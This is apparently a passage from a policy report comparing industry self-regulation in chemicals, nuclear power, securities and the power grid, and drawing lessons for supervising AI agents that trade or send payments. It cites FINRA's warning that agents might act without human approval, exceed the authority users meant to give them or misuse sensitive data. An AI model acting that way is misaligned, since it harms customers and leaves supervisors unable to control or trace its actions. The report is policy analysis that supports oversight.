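Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis, which compared each firm with itself over time, found no significant difference, but it relied only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme had made its members worse, but more confident that it had not made them improve faster.

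The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a company could truthfully report large reductions even if Responsible Care had not caused them. After 1990, non-members cut emissions faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. Campaigners may have turned their attention to firms outside the programme, in which case membership would have protected companies from the pressure that was pushing others to cut emissions. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

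Two 2013 studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger followed the industry until 2001. In one, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. In the other, membership substantially reduced accidents. The difference may be due to managers' incentives. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, so managers already want to prevent one and may welcome advice on how to do it. Routine emissions do the company much less harm.

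The chemical industry told Duke's student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle, that the criticism was out of date. It said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report had credited the research with helping to improve Responsible Care.

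### Nuclear power

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the strongest case for an industry policing itself. American utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It sets standards for running nuclear plants and sends teams to check whether each plant meets them. The teams include experienced staff from other utilities, who spend about two weeks watching operators work.

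INPO scores each plant it evaluates from 1, the best, to 4. It shares the scores with the heads of other utilities but does not publish them. Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how much executives disliked having a poor score announced in front of their peers. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more willing to admit problems, but it also keeps the public from judging INPO's work.

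A low score also costs a plant money, because its insurer takes INPO's evaluations into account when setting premiums. The utilities set up this insurer, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, in 1980, and it requires the plants it insures to belong to INPO. A plant could not easily do without this insurance, which gives the insurer power similar to what wholesalers had over comic-book publishers.

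The title of Rees's book refers to the utilities' shared fate. Another serious accident anywhere in the country could have turned the public against every reactor. Federal law also requires all reactor operators to contribute if the damages from an accident at one plant exceed that plant's insurance. Chemical companies shared a reputation too, but each could pollute a little more without much effect on the others.

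The utilities also had less to gain by cheating than the firms in the two-firm example. Most utilities in the 1980s were local monopolies whose prices state regulators set, so a utility that saved money on safety won no customers from its neighbours. To explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care, King and Lenox mention this, the small number of companies involved, and the presence of a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They quote Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

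INPO needed the NRC at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where peer pressure was not enough until a shutdown was costing the owner money every day. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, had done little in response. In March 1987 the NRC learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives soon left.

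Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, though the NRC deserves some of the credit because it had tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. But INPO has missed serious problems. Neither it nor the NRC noticed that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. When workers found the damage in 2002, about a centimetre of lining was left to hold in the pressure.

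A lack of competition between utilities helped INPO, but the institute still inspects American reactors even though many have sold their power in competitive markets since the late 1990s. Competition may be less of a threat to self-regulation in nuclear power because a well-run reactor shuts down less often and so has more electricity to sell.

### Why codes ended or survived

Competition undermined the film code before 1934 and the first comics code, when both were weakly enforced. It explains much less about how the later codes ended. The later film and comics codes lost influence when cinemas and shops stopped requiring a seal, which mattered less to them as tastes changed. Most of the industry still supported the broadcasting code when the government sued.

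A code's survival doesn't prove that it worked, either. Responsible Care may have lasted partly because it required so little of its members. INPO required more, and the insurer and the NRC could penalize members that refused.

In *Self-Regulation and the Media* (1999), Angela Campbell reviewed codes in film, comics, broadcasting and several other media. She concluded that self-regulation rarely lives up to the claims made for it, though she thought it sometimes useful as a supplement to government regulation. She attributed its success or failure to five factors: the industry's incentives, the government's ability to regulate, measurable standards, public participation and the structure of the industry.

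Compliance with standards for supervising AI agents would be particularly hard to measure. Breen's staff could find a violation by reading a script, and the NAB could time commercials with a stopwatch. Researchers could judge Responsible Care only because the government made factories report their emissions. A payment made by an agent doesn't show whether a human supervised it, so an inspector's task would be closer to INPO's at Peach Bottom, where some operators were asleep at their posts.

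## How does FINRA make firms supervise people and software?

FINRA could not watch more than 600,000 brokers itself, so it requires each firm to supervise its own staff, write down how it does so, and keep evidence. FINRA then examines the firm's system. A firm can break these rules by supervising badly even if none of its brokers cheats a customer. The rules were written for people, but they also apply to trading algorithms and AI agents.

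### Where FINRA gets its power

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 put stock exchanges under the SEC, but many dealers traded outside the exchanges and belonged to no self-regulator. The Maloney Act of 1938 let them form associations under SEC supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered as one the next year.

Membership was voluntary at first, but the Act gave firms a strong reason to join. It let the NASD forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave each other, so a firm that stayed out had to trade on the same terms as the public. Cinemas had applied similar pressure by refusing to show films without a seal. But Congress had authorised the NASD's restriction, which gave the NASD a defence against antitrust suits that the broadcasters never had.

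Some firms stayed out anyway, and from the 1960s the SEC regulated them directly. In 1983 Congress ended that arrangement and required nearly every broker-dealer that serves the public to join. FINRA was formed in 2007, when the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that policed its member firms. Many large firms had belonged to both and followed two overlapping rulebooks. The SEC sends its own inspectors to check FINRA's work.

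### One rule from first draft to appeal court

FINRA created Rule 3110, its main rule on supervision, by combining the two rulebooks. The rule went through the process that FINRA describes in its quarterly policy agenda, in which committees advise staff on a proposal and the Board of Governors votes on it. FINRA may then ask for public comments before filing the proposal with the SEC, whose review can take up to 240 days, including any extended proceedings.

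FINRA published a draft of the new rule in 2008 and filed a version with the SEC in 2011, but withdrew it a few months later. It filed a revised version in 2013, which the SEC approved that December. According to a FINRA notice to members, the new rule and its companion, Rule 3120, replaced the older NASD and Stock Exchange rules on 1 December 2014.

Thaddeus North, the chief compliance officer of a small brokerage firm, took a supervision case through every level of appeal. The case arose under the old NASD rule, which imposed much the same duty as Rule 3110. FINRA found that North had not set up a reasonable system for reviewing employees' electronic messages and had not reviewed the messages adequately. It also found that he had failed to report a relationship with someone whose record disqualified them from the industry.

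FINRA fined and suspended North. He lost before a FINRA hearing panel and again on appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council. The SEC upheld the decision in October 2018, and a federal appeals court in Washington rejected his challenge in 2020. The SEC wrote that it would not normally second-guess a compliance officer's good-faith judgement after a reasonable inquiry. It said it would expect to hold officers liable if they failed to carry out, in any meaningful way, a programme they were directly responsible for.

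The case shows that a supervisor can personally lose money and work for failing to supervise. This changes the incentives in the two-firm example, because a supervisor who could be suspended has a reason to resist a cut that would raise the firm's profits.

### What Rule 3110 requires

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires every firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules. The firm must put its procedures in writing, enforce them, and amend them promptly when the law or its own system changes. The procedures must list each supervisor's title, location and responsibilities. The firm must also keep, for at least three years, a record of who its supervisors were and when they served.

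A firm must assign every registered person, such as a broker, to a supervisor. Many supervisory tasks require a registered principal, a manager who has qualified with FINRA to supervise. Supervisors may not oversee their own work, and nobody they supervise may set their pay or decide whether they keep their job. A very small firm can make exceptions to these restrictions if it documents why it has to and how it supervises instead.

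A registered principal must review all of the firm's securities transactions and record the review in writing. Examining every transaction closely would be an enormous task at a large broker, so a note to the rule lets the firm choose by risk which ones to examine in detail. The firm's method must focus on the areas with the most numerous and most serious potential violations.

The rule similarly requires a principal to review certain categories of messages, including customer complaints and instructions about money, and lets the firm decide how much of the rest to check. The record must identify the reviewer, the message, the date, and any action the firm took on a significant problem. FINRA adds that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". The same standard for agents would rule out clicking through approval prompts without reading them, though a firm could not detect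 this from the record alone.

FINRA examines firms, but firms must also inspect their own offices. They must inspect offices that supervise others at least once a year, and ordinary branches at least every three years. FINRA presumes the same three-year limit for smaller locations, such as some home offices, unless the firm documents a reason for waiting longer. The inspector cannot work at the office or report to anyone who does. Since 2024, FINRA has run a pilot programme that lets firms do many of these inspections remotely. Shaw (2026) reports in *FINRA moves to make remote inspections permanent for brokerages* that FINRA was satisfied enough with the results to seek a permanent policy.

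Under the inspection rule, a firm that sends a customer's money to someone else must have procedures for confirming the transfer with the customer, notifying them or following up, and it must be able to document this. Notice after the transfer can be enough, so FINRA does not require a person to approve each payment beforehand, even for the transfers that thieves most want to make.

### Testing the system and signing for it

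Rule 3120 requires a firm to test whether its supervisory procedures work and to fix them if they don't. At least once a year, the principals in charge must send senior management a report on the tests, the significant problems they found and any changes to the procedures. Firms with gross revenue of $200 million or more must also include, among other things, figures on customer complaints and internal investigations.

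Rule 3130 requires the chief executive to certify each year that the firm has processes to establish, maintain, review, test and modify its compliance procedures. The chief executive must also have met the chief compliance officer in the previous 12 months to discuss these processes. The certification does not guarantee that nobody at the firm broke a rule. Its main use is to make it harder for the chief executive, who controls the budget, to claim ignorance of how the firm supervises its business. In June 2026 FINRA was drafting a change to the certification's annual deadline.

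All of these duties use the phrase "reasonably designed". FINRA lists what firms must consider when designing their procedures, including their size and structure, the complexity of their products, the volume of their business, and their employees' disciplinary records. Firms must also respond to "red flags", meaning signs of possible misconduct. A system that suits a firm with five brokers could therefore be unreasonable at a firm with 5,000, and a reasonable system can become unreasonable if the firm ignores a warning.

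A single violation does not prove that a firm's system was unreasonable. Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, said at an industry conference in 2026 that even a robust compliance programme may not prevent every individual lapse, according to Mondaq's *FINRA President and CEO Robert Cook Provides Update on FINRA Forward*. He said FINRA would still bring cases over underlying misconduct or a genuine breakdown in supervision.

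This standard suits a fast-changing industry because FINRA does not have to rewrite Rule 3110 whenever firms adopt a new tool. But it makes cheating harder to define. A firm that cuts its supervisors from 210 to 21, as in the earlier payment example, can argue that better software made the smaller number reasonable. FINRA would have to show that it didn't, whereas it could check compliance with a fixed ratio just by counting.

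### Software that trades faster than people can watch

Rule 3110 mostly concerns "associated persons", a term that covers a firm's partners, officers and employees. An algorithm is not an associated person, so no clause requires a firm to assign it to a supervisor as it would a broker. The rule still applies to software because a firm must supervise the employees who build or use it, as well as every type of business the firm conducts.

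In 2010, the SEC added a more specific duty for automated trading, the market access rule. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar trading system, including those that let customers use their connection. Before orders reach the market, the broker's controls must block those above preset credit or capital limits and catch those that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must keep direct authority over these controls and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

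Under the market access rule, people set the limits and software enforces them, so a person does not have to approve each order. This is the only practical approach when a system sends thousands of orders a second. It works only if someone has connected the limits to the system that trades.

#### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC explained how this happened in its order of October 2013.

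Knight used a program that split large orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The program still contained Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending small orders once they had filled the large one. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed trades to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the large order was filled.

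In July 2012 Knight installed new code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code reused a flag, a software switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of Knight's eight servers when copying the code. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that referred to the program and included the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

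When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg and kept buying and selling without counting what it had already traded. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. The trades left the firm with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where these positions built up, but had not connected the limit to the controls that could block orders. Knight relied on people to watch another system that displayed its positions but gave no automatic alarm. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

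Knight's staff had the power to stop the system but did not understand what it was doing. The firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so even meeting the illustrative rule's one-minute limit for stopping an agent would have been expensive. A working limit on the account could have stopped the trading much earlier, without anyone diagnosing the fault.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. It faulted the firm's controls, its procedures for installing code and responding to incidents, and its chief executive's certification. The fine was less than 3 percent of Knight's loss. Outside investors had to rescue the firm within days of the loss, and it later merged with a rival.

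Fear of punishment could hardly have added much to Knight's reasons for avoiding such a loss, because the firm would suffer most of the damage itself, as with explosions at chemical plants. The two-firm example therefore explains little about this failure. A rule can still help by making a firm do a dull check that it would otherwise skip. Competition is a greater danger when an agent's mistakes mainly hurt customers, because the firm can save money on supervision without bearing all of the harm.

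#### What FINRA told firms after Knight

In March 2015 FINRA issued Regulatory Notice 15-09 on supervising algorithmic trading. FINRA encouraged firms to have people from different departments assess the risks of a trading strategy, to track code changes, and to test software before using it in the market. It also suggested introducing new code gradually, monitoring it for unexpected behaviour, and being able to switch off a malfunctioning algorithm quickly. Several of these practices closely match the safeguards that failed or were missing at Knight.

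The notice presented them as effective practices, so a firm that chose another method did not automatically break a rule. But a firm with no way to stop a faulty algorithm would struggle to convince an examiner that its supervisory system was reasonable. FINRA later required people who design trading algorithms to pass a qualification exam.

FINRA has also punished a firm for letting software make decisions about customers with too little supervision. In June 2021 the online broker Robinhood agreed to pay about $70 million, including a $57 million fine, for a range of failures. One was its use of "option account approval bots" to decide which customers could trade options, a risky kind of contract, with only limited oversight by its principals. The bots approved some customers under 21 who claimed more than three years' experience trading options. FINRA brought the case without a special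 rule for bots, but only after the software had made bad decisions about customers.

### Generative AI and agents

FINRA has so far taken the same approach to generative AI, which produces text, code or other content. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, from June 2024, it reminded firms that its rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. It also said that if a firm uses generative AI to help supervise its staff, for example by reviewing emails, the firm's procedures should address the model's reliability and accuracy.

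FINRA first covered AI agents in its annual oversight report in December 2025, as Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes. FINRA (2025) warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, or misuse sensitive data. It also warned that an agent's many steps could be hard to trace afterwards, and that a badly chosen goal could lead an agent to harm investors. It suggested that firms consider supervisory processes specific to the type of agent.

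The table separates existing duties from the suggestions in the 2025 report.

| Subject | What the rules require | What FINRA suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A principal reviews transactions and certain messages, and can use risk to decide which transactions to examine closely. | Have people review a model's outputs, and decide where an agent needs a "human in the loop". |
| Records | The firm keeps its business communications and evidence that someone reviewed those that need review. | Store prompts and outputs, record which version of a model was in use, and track agents' actions and decisions. |
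| Testing | The firm tests its supervisory procedures and reports the results to senior management every year. | Test the model itself for privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy. |
| Limits | A broker with direct market access blocks orders that exceed preset limits or look like mistakes. | Set guardrails that restrict what an agent can do or decide. |

The report's suggestions can overlap with existing duties. For instance, if an agent emails a customer about a trade, the firm may have to keep the email as a business record whether or not it keeps a general log of prompts. But FINRA states that the report itself creates no requirements beyond the existing rules.

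Law firms have read more into the report than that. DLA Piper (2025) concludes that FINRA expects at least some human oversight, modified quality-control testing, or both, from a firm that wants to show its procedures are reasonable. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) argues that a firm's obligations shift materially once its AI can take actions. They may be right about how examiners will behave, since a brokerage that let an agent trade with nobody checking its work would have trouble defending its supervisory system as reasonable. But neither reading specifies how much checking would be enough, so a cautious firm and a careless one could choose very different amounts.

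In January 2026 FINRA published what its staff had learned from talking to firms about agents. Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, describes six types that firms were beginning to explore:

- agents that converse with users and carry out their requests
- agents that write and test software
- agents that look for fraud
- agents that monitor trading and possible money laundering
- agents that automate business processes
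- agents that devise trading strategies and execute trades

Ruppert, who helps lead FINRA's work on AI, says agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may be less predictable than ordinary supervision is designed for. A new broker might ask a manager about a strange instruction from a customer. Firms cannot count on an agent to do the same, so they have to decide in advance which situations need a person.

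Agents that monitor trading raise a further problem because they do part of the supervisor's job. Rule 3110 lets a principal delegate parts of message review to unregistered people, but the principal remains responsible for the result. If the same approach applied to software, an agent could sort messages while a person remained responsible for its mistakes. It would still be unclear how many of the agent's decisions that person had to check.

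Ruppert's observations, like the oversight report, carry a disclaimer that they create no new requirements. FINRA's June 2026 agenda listed 23 priorities, including office inspections, electronic delivery of documents and the chief executive's certification, but no rule on AI agents. That month, FINRA (2026) also listed a webinar on AI and supervision among its events. FINRA released its last oversight report on 9 December 2025 and does not appear to have published the next one by 5 December 2026.

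### When the customer runs the agent

Firms have moved faster. At the end of September 2026, Robinhood began offering trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). A customer chooses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gives it instructions in plain English. The agent can buy a stock once or run a strategy while the customer sleeps.

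Robinhood gives each agent a separate trading account and lets customers limit how much it can trade at a time. Customers can also require the agent to ask for approval before each trade, but Robinhood leaves that decision to them, and they may have no experience of supervising anything.

This arrangement makes it harder to say who should supervise the agent. FINRA has authority over Robinhood but not over its customers. Robinhood must still supervise its own business, and the market access rule applies to whichever broker sends an order to an exchange. Neither duty requires the customer to watch the agent. Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and it compares the agents' suggestions and actions to a customer asking the internet or a friend. Roberts considers it unclear who would be legally liable if something went wrong.

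Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, had already written to SEC chairman Paul Atkins in June about brokers that let customers use AI agents to trade. They asked what protections investors had and, according to *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026), what legal responsibilities brokers, AI developers and the agents themselves had.

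### The numbers FINRA leaves to firms

FINRA does not specify how many agent actions a person must approve or how many supervisors a firm needs for its agents. It has no equivalent of the $10,000 threshold, the 20 agents per supervisor or the two percent sample in the illustrative payment rule. A firm could adopt all three, or choose much weaker figures and try to show that they were reasonable for its business.

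There are good reasons not to require approval of everything. Robinhood told Roberts that agents were already transacting on its platform nearly 30 million times a day. At ten seconds per transaction, reviewing them all would take about 83,000 hours a day, which would require more than 10,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing a two percent sample would still require about 208 people. Many transactions are probably small and routine, so reviewers would usually find nothing.

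FINRA has one rule that resembles a staffing ratio. Each office that carries out certain functions, such as executing orders or approving new accounts, must have a principal who is regularly present. FINRA presumes that one principal will not fill this role at more than one office. A firm can assign a principal to several offices, but it must consider whether that person has the time and qualifications to cover them all, and document why the arrangement is reasonable. FINRA can then scrutinise the firm's reasons.

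A supervision minimum for agents could take the same form. The rule might presume that one person can watch no more than 20 agents that move money, but let a firm assign more if it documented tests showing that the person still noticed problems and stopped them in time. Examiners would have a number to start from, and a firm with better tools could use them without waiting for a new rule. A firm that wanted fewer supervisors would have to produce evidence, which it may never have to do under the present standard unless an examiner asks.

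## How did power grid standards become mandatory, and how does NERC enforce them?

FINRA lets each firm decide how closely people should watch its software. NERC is more specific about the people who run the power grid. Its standards cover how often a control room must assess the grid and how operators must learn of alarm failures. Utilities could ignore these standards without penalty until Congress changed the law after a blackout in August 2003. On the afternoon of the blackout, operators at an Ohio utility relied for almost an hour and a half on an alarm system that had stopped working.

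### Voluntary standards

The electricity industry founded NERC in 1968 in response to the 1965 Northeast blackout. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), NERC relied on reciprocity, peer pressure and the industry's shared interest in avoiding blackouts.

Power companies had a real interest in one another's reliability because electricity flows along every available path between power plants and customers. When one company's line fails, its power shifts at once to other lines, including those of neighbouring companies. NERC's central rule therefore required the operators in each control room to run their part of the grid so that the loss of any single line or generator would not bring down others. After such a loss, they had 30 minutes to restore the safety margin.

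NERC could do little to make utilities follow this rule. Its audits were irregular and incomplete, and a utility that failed one did not have to fix the problem. The industry also voted on the standards and paid for NERC through ten regional councils, so NERC depended on the companies it was supposed to judge. Many standards were vague enough for a utility to interpret as it liked.

Some regions had partial substitutes for a law. For example, many western power companies wrote the standards into their contracts for buying electricity, much as card networks do with PCI DSS. But as wholesale power markets became more competitive, the industry increasingly doubted that voluntary compliance was enough, and by 2003 NERC itself was asking for a law.

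### The blackout of 14 August 2003

FirstEnergy ran the grid in much of northern Ohio. The afternoon was hot, but demand for power was below its record high. At 13:31 a generating unit near Cleveland shut down, which made the area more dependent on electricity from elsewhere. The grid could still have survived the loss of any one line.

At 14:14 FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled. Operators relied on sounds and on-screen messages to learn when equipment failed, and had no separate warning if the alarms themselves failed. The main server running the software crashed at 14:41. The stalled program then moved to a backup server, which crashed 13 minutes later.

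Both crashes automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff. The staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. They had not told the control room about the crashes, and they did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working.

At 15:05 a major transmission line touched a tree and shut off while carrying only 44 percent of its rated limit, and its power moved to other lines. Two more major lines hit trees at 15:32 and 15:41, also while carrying less than their limits. FirstEnergy had let the trees grow too tall.

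People outside FirstEnergy's control room noticed the trouble. A neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called at 14:32 and 15:19 about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm, so they discounted the report. An operator at a nuclear plant called three times about voltage swings.

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw reliability across the region, should have been able to help. But one of its analysts had switched off the automatic trigger for an important monitoring program while fixing an error, then forgotten to turn it back on before going to lunch. The program was not fully working again until 16:04.

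At 15:42 a FirstEnergy operator told the computer staff that nothing on the screens seemed to be updating. A few minutes later the shift supervisor warned a manager that they appeared to be losing the system. For about 20 more minutes, FirstEnergy could still have prevented the wider blackout by deliberately cutting off some customers (shedding load).

The task force calculated that shedding 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron would have been enough to prevent the wider blackout. This was about 22 percent of local demand, so the operators would have had to cut power to a large part of two cities before the wider blackout began. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for shedding load, and its operators did not try to do it manually.

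Just before 16:06, another major line disconnected under the extra load. Protective devices on other lines responded to the surging power as if it were a short circuit and disconnected those lines too. By then, nobody could have stopped the cascade. By 16:13, more than 500 generating units had shut down, and about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario had lost power. The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand, about 40 times what FirstEnergy needed to shed. Some Americans had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost to the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

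### Violations without penalties

NERC found seven violations of its standards. Four were FirstEnergy's:

- It did not return the grid to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line.
- It did not warn its neighbours of the emergency.
- It did not use its analysis software to assess the state of the grid.
- Its monitoring equipment did not adequately alert operators to the trouble.

The other three concerned MISO and PJM, which oversaw the neighbouring region. They included MISO's use of out-of-date data and the lack of a joint procedure for problems near their shared boundary. NERC had no power to fine anyone for any of this. Trees had disabled all three lines, but NERC's standards contained no specific requirements for trimming trees.

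The task force made 46 recommendations. The most important, in its view, was that Congress should make the standards mandatory and enforceable, with penalties. It also wanted a surcharge on electricity transmission to pay for NERC, so that NERC would no longer depend on the companies it oversaw.

The task force thought that clear, mandatory standards might have prevented the blackout. In the preceding years, the threat of a fine could have given FirstEnergy's managers a reason to pay for tree trimming, emergency training and a better alarm system. It could not have helped the operators on the afternoon of the blackout, because they did not know they had a problem.

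### What Congress changed

Bills to make the standards mandatory were already before Congress when the task force reported in April 2004. The change became law in August 2005 as section 215 of the Federal Power Act (in Title 16 of the U.S. Code).

Section 215 lets FERC certify one private organization to write and enforce standards for the bulk power system, which includes large power plants and the high-voltage network but not local distribution. The organization must be independent of the companies it regulates while giving them fair representation in choosing its directors. FERC chose NERC in July 2006, according to FMLink's *FERC approves 83 NERC reliability standards* (2007).

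FERC can approve a standard only if it is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, but it may not defer to NERC on how a standard would affect competition. This division is sensible because engineers from large utilities know more than FERC about voltage but also stand to gain from rules that burden smaller rivals.

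FERC can send a standard back or order a new one, but it cannot write the text itself. Unlike the SEC, it has no deadline for its decision.

NERC had proposed 107 standards by 2007. FERC approved 83 of them that March and held back the other 24 until it had more information. It also ordered significant improvements to 56 of the 83, according to FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007). FERC chose to enforce imperfect standards rather than wait for NERC to fix them, and the approved standards took effect on 18 June 2007.

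When Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, it also amended a separate part of the Act to allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Inflation adjustments had raised this maximum to almost $1.6 million by 2025. A daily maximum is useful against violations that are hard to detect, because the possible fine grows while the violation continues. In the two-firm example, a regulator that caught only 5 percent of offenders needed a fine of more than $60 million. At $1 million a day, the maximum fine for a single violation would reach that after about two months. Actual penalties are usually far below the maximum, partly because section 215 requires them to bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation.

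### How NERC makes a standard

*FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (Patel, 2026) reports that FERC used its power to order a standard in July 2026, when it told NERC to write mandatory rules for data centers and other large computing sites. A sudden change in how much power these sites draw can disturb the grid around them. Under the order, some AI companies may have to follow NERC standards for their electricity before they have to follow standards for their agents.

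NERC's *White Paper One page Summary* divides standard-setting into initiation, development and balloting. Initiation starts with a formal request, which can come from the industry, NERC or the public, or follow a FERC order. A team of mostly industry experts then drafts the standard and revises it after public comment.

The ballot divides voters into ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, large electricity users and government bodies. NERC calculates the share of each segment that voted yes and combines these shares, giving less weight to segments with very few voters. This prevents the largest segment from winning simply because it has the most members. A standard needs two-thirds support to pass.

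A company that votes against a standard must still follow it once FERC approves it. In July 2026, a revised standard for how solar farms, wind farms and batteries behave during grid disturbances passed with 88 percent support, although the New York State Reliability Council voted against it (NYSRC, *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary*, 2026).

NERC's board then decides whether to adopt the standard and file it with FERC. If the industry votes down a standard that FERC has ordered, the board has special powers to get past the failed ballot, so the industry cannot block FERC indefinitely. The board invoked these powers in August 2024 after voters rejected a draft of the standard on solar, wind and batteries. A revised draft passed that autumn.

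The data center standards passed their final ballot in October 2026. They would cover sites that draw at least 50 megawatts and connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Four months from order to filing is unusually quick. NERC's board had accepted plans in February to speed up its normal process.

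### From a broken alarm to a penalty

NERC keeps a register of the companies that must comply and the functions each performs, since a standard for control rooms would make little sense for a company that only owns a power plant. It delegates most of the inspection work to six regional entities. Section 215 requires each entity's board to be independent, balanced among the different parts of the industry, or a mixture of the two.

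The regional entities audit companies that run control rooms at least every three years and choose other audits largely based on risk. They also make spot checks, investigate complaints and require some companies to certify their own compliance. FERC's staff audit some companies' cybersecurity directly, and FERC published lessons from its 2026 audits in October. Companies report many violations themselves, partly because this can reduce the penalty.

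Suppose a utility discovers that the software meant to warn operators of an alarm failure has not worked for 40 days. The case could go through these steps:

1. The utility reports the violation to its regional entity and repairs the software.
2. It submits a mitigation plan, which explains the cause, what it will do to prevent a repeat, and when it will finish.
3. The regional entity checks the facts and judges how much danger the failure created. If the danger was minimal, it can record the violation and close the case without a fine once the utility has fixed the problem.
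4. For a more serious violation, the regional entity proposes a penalty. The utility can settle, or contest the violation or the penalty at a hearing and then appeal within NERC.
5. NERC files a notice of penalty with FERC, along with the record of the case. The penalty can take effect on the 31st day after filing.
6. The utility has 30 days from the filing to ask FERC for a review, and FERC can also begin one itself. FERC can uphold, change or cancel the penalty. The utility can then go to a federal appeals court.

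The utility could face a fine of up to $40 million at the original maximum of $1 million a day. If it reported the fault promptly and fixed it, it would probably pay a tiny fraction of that or nothing. This leniency makes sense if NERC mainly wants to learn about faults, because a utility that expected a large fine would have more reason to hide them.

FERC can also investigate and punish a company without waiting for NERC, and it can act against NERC or a regional entity that fails to follow FERC's orders.

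### Standards for the people who watch the grid

Several of NERC's mandatory standards address mistakes that operators and computer staff made in 2003. The table applies these standards to a person who supervises payment agents. The right-hand column is an illustration, and no regulator has proposed it.

| Subject | What the grid standards require | A version for payment agents |
|---|---|---|
| Regular assessment (TOP-001) | At least every 30 minutes, someone must assess the state of the grid and what would happen if a line or generator failed. | At fixed intervals, the firm checks what its agents are doing and how much they could lose if one malfunctioned. |
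| Failed alarms (TOP-010) | A separate monitor must tell operators if their alarm software stops working. | A separate program warns the supervisor if the feed of agent activity or the alerts stop. |
| Work on monitoring tools (TOP-001) | Operators must have authority to approve planned outages of these tools. The company must tell its regional coordinator and affected neighbours about planned outages, and about unplanned ones of 30 minutes or more. | Engineers cannot switch off the monitoring without the supervisor's agreement. The firm tells affected partners, such as its bank, about long failures. |
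| Loss of the control room (EOP-008) | The company must have a plan to get backup facilities fully working within two hours. | A second team can see and stop the agents if the first loses access. |
| Emergency cuts (EOP-011) | The company must have a plan that lets operators shed load fast enough to deal with an emergency. | The supervisor has a tested way to stop one agent or all of them. |

The standard on failed alarms would probably be the easiest to adapt. It addresses the risk that a supervisor who watches an agent, with the power to stop it, will mistake a failed activity feed for a lack of activity. A firm could test the separate warning for a failed feed by briefly cutting off the feed, and an examiner could ask to see the results. These would show whether the warning worked, but not whether anyone was paying attention when it went off.

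The time limits would need to be much shorter, because the agent that could send nearly $600,000 in a minute under the illustrative payment rule could send almost $18 million in 30 minutes. As in the Knight Capital case, software would have to enforce spending limits between the human checks.

A supervision minimum for agents could also be stricter than the grid's rule by requiring agents to stop automatically if nobody can see what they are doing. When monitoring fails, grid operators have to keep the power on while they find another way to watch the grid, because shutting it down would cause the blackout they are trying to avoid. Most payment agents, however, could pause. Agents that would cause harm by stopping halfway through a task, such as some in hospitals, would need a backup supervisor instead.

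#### Permission to pull the plug

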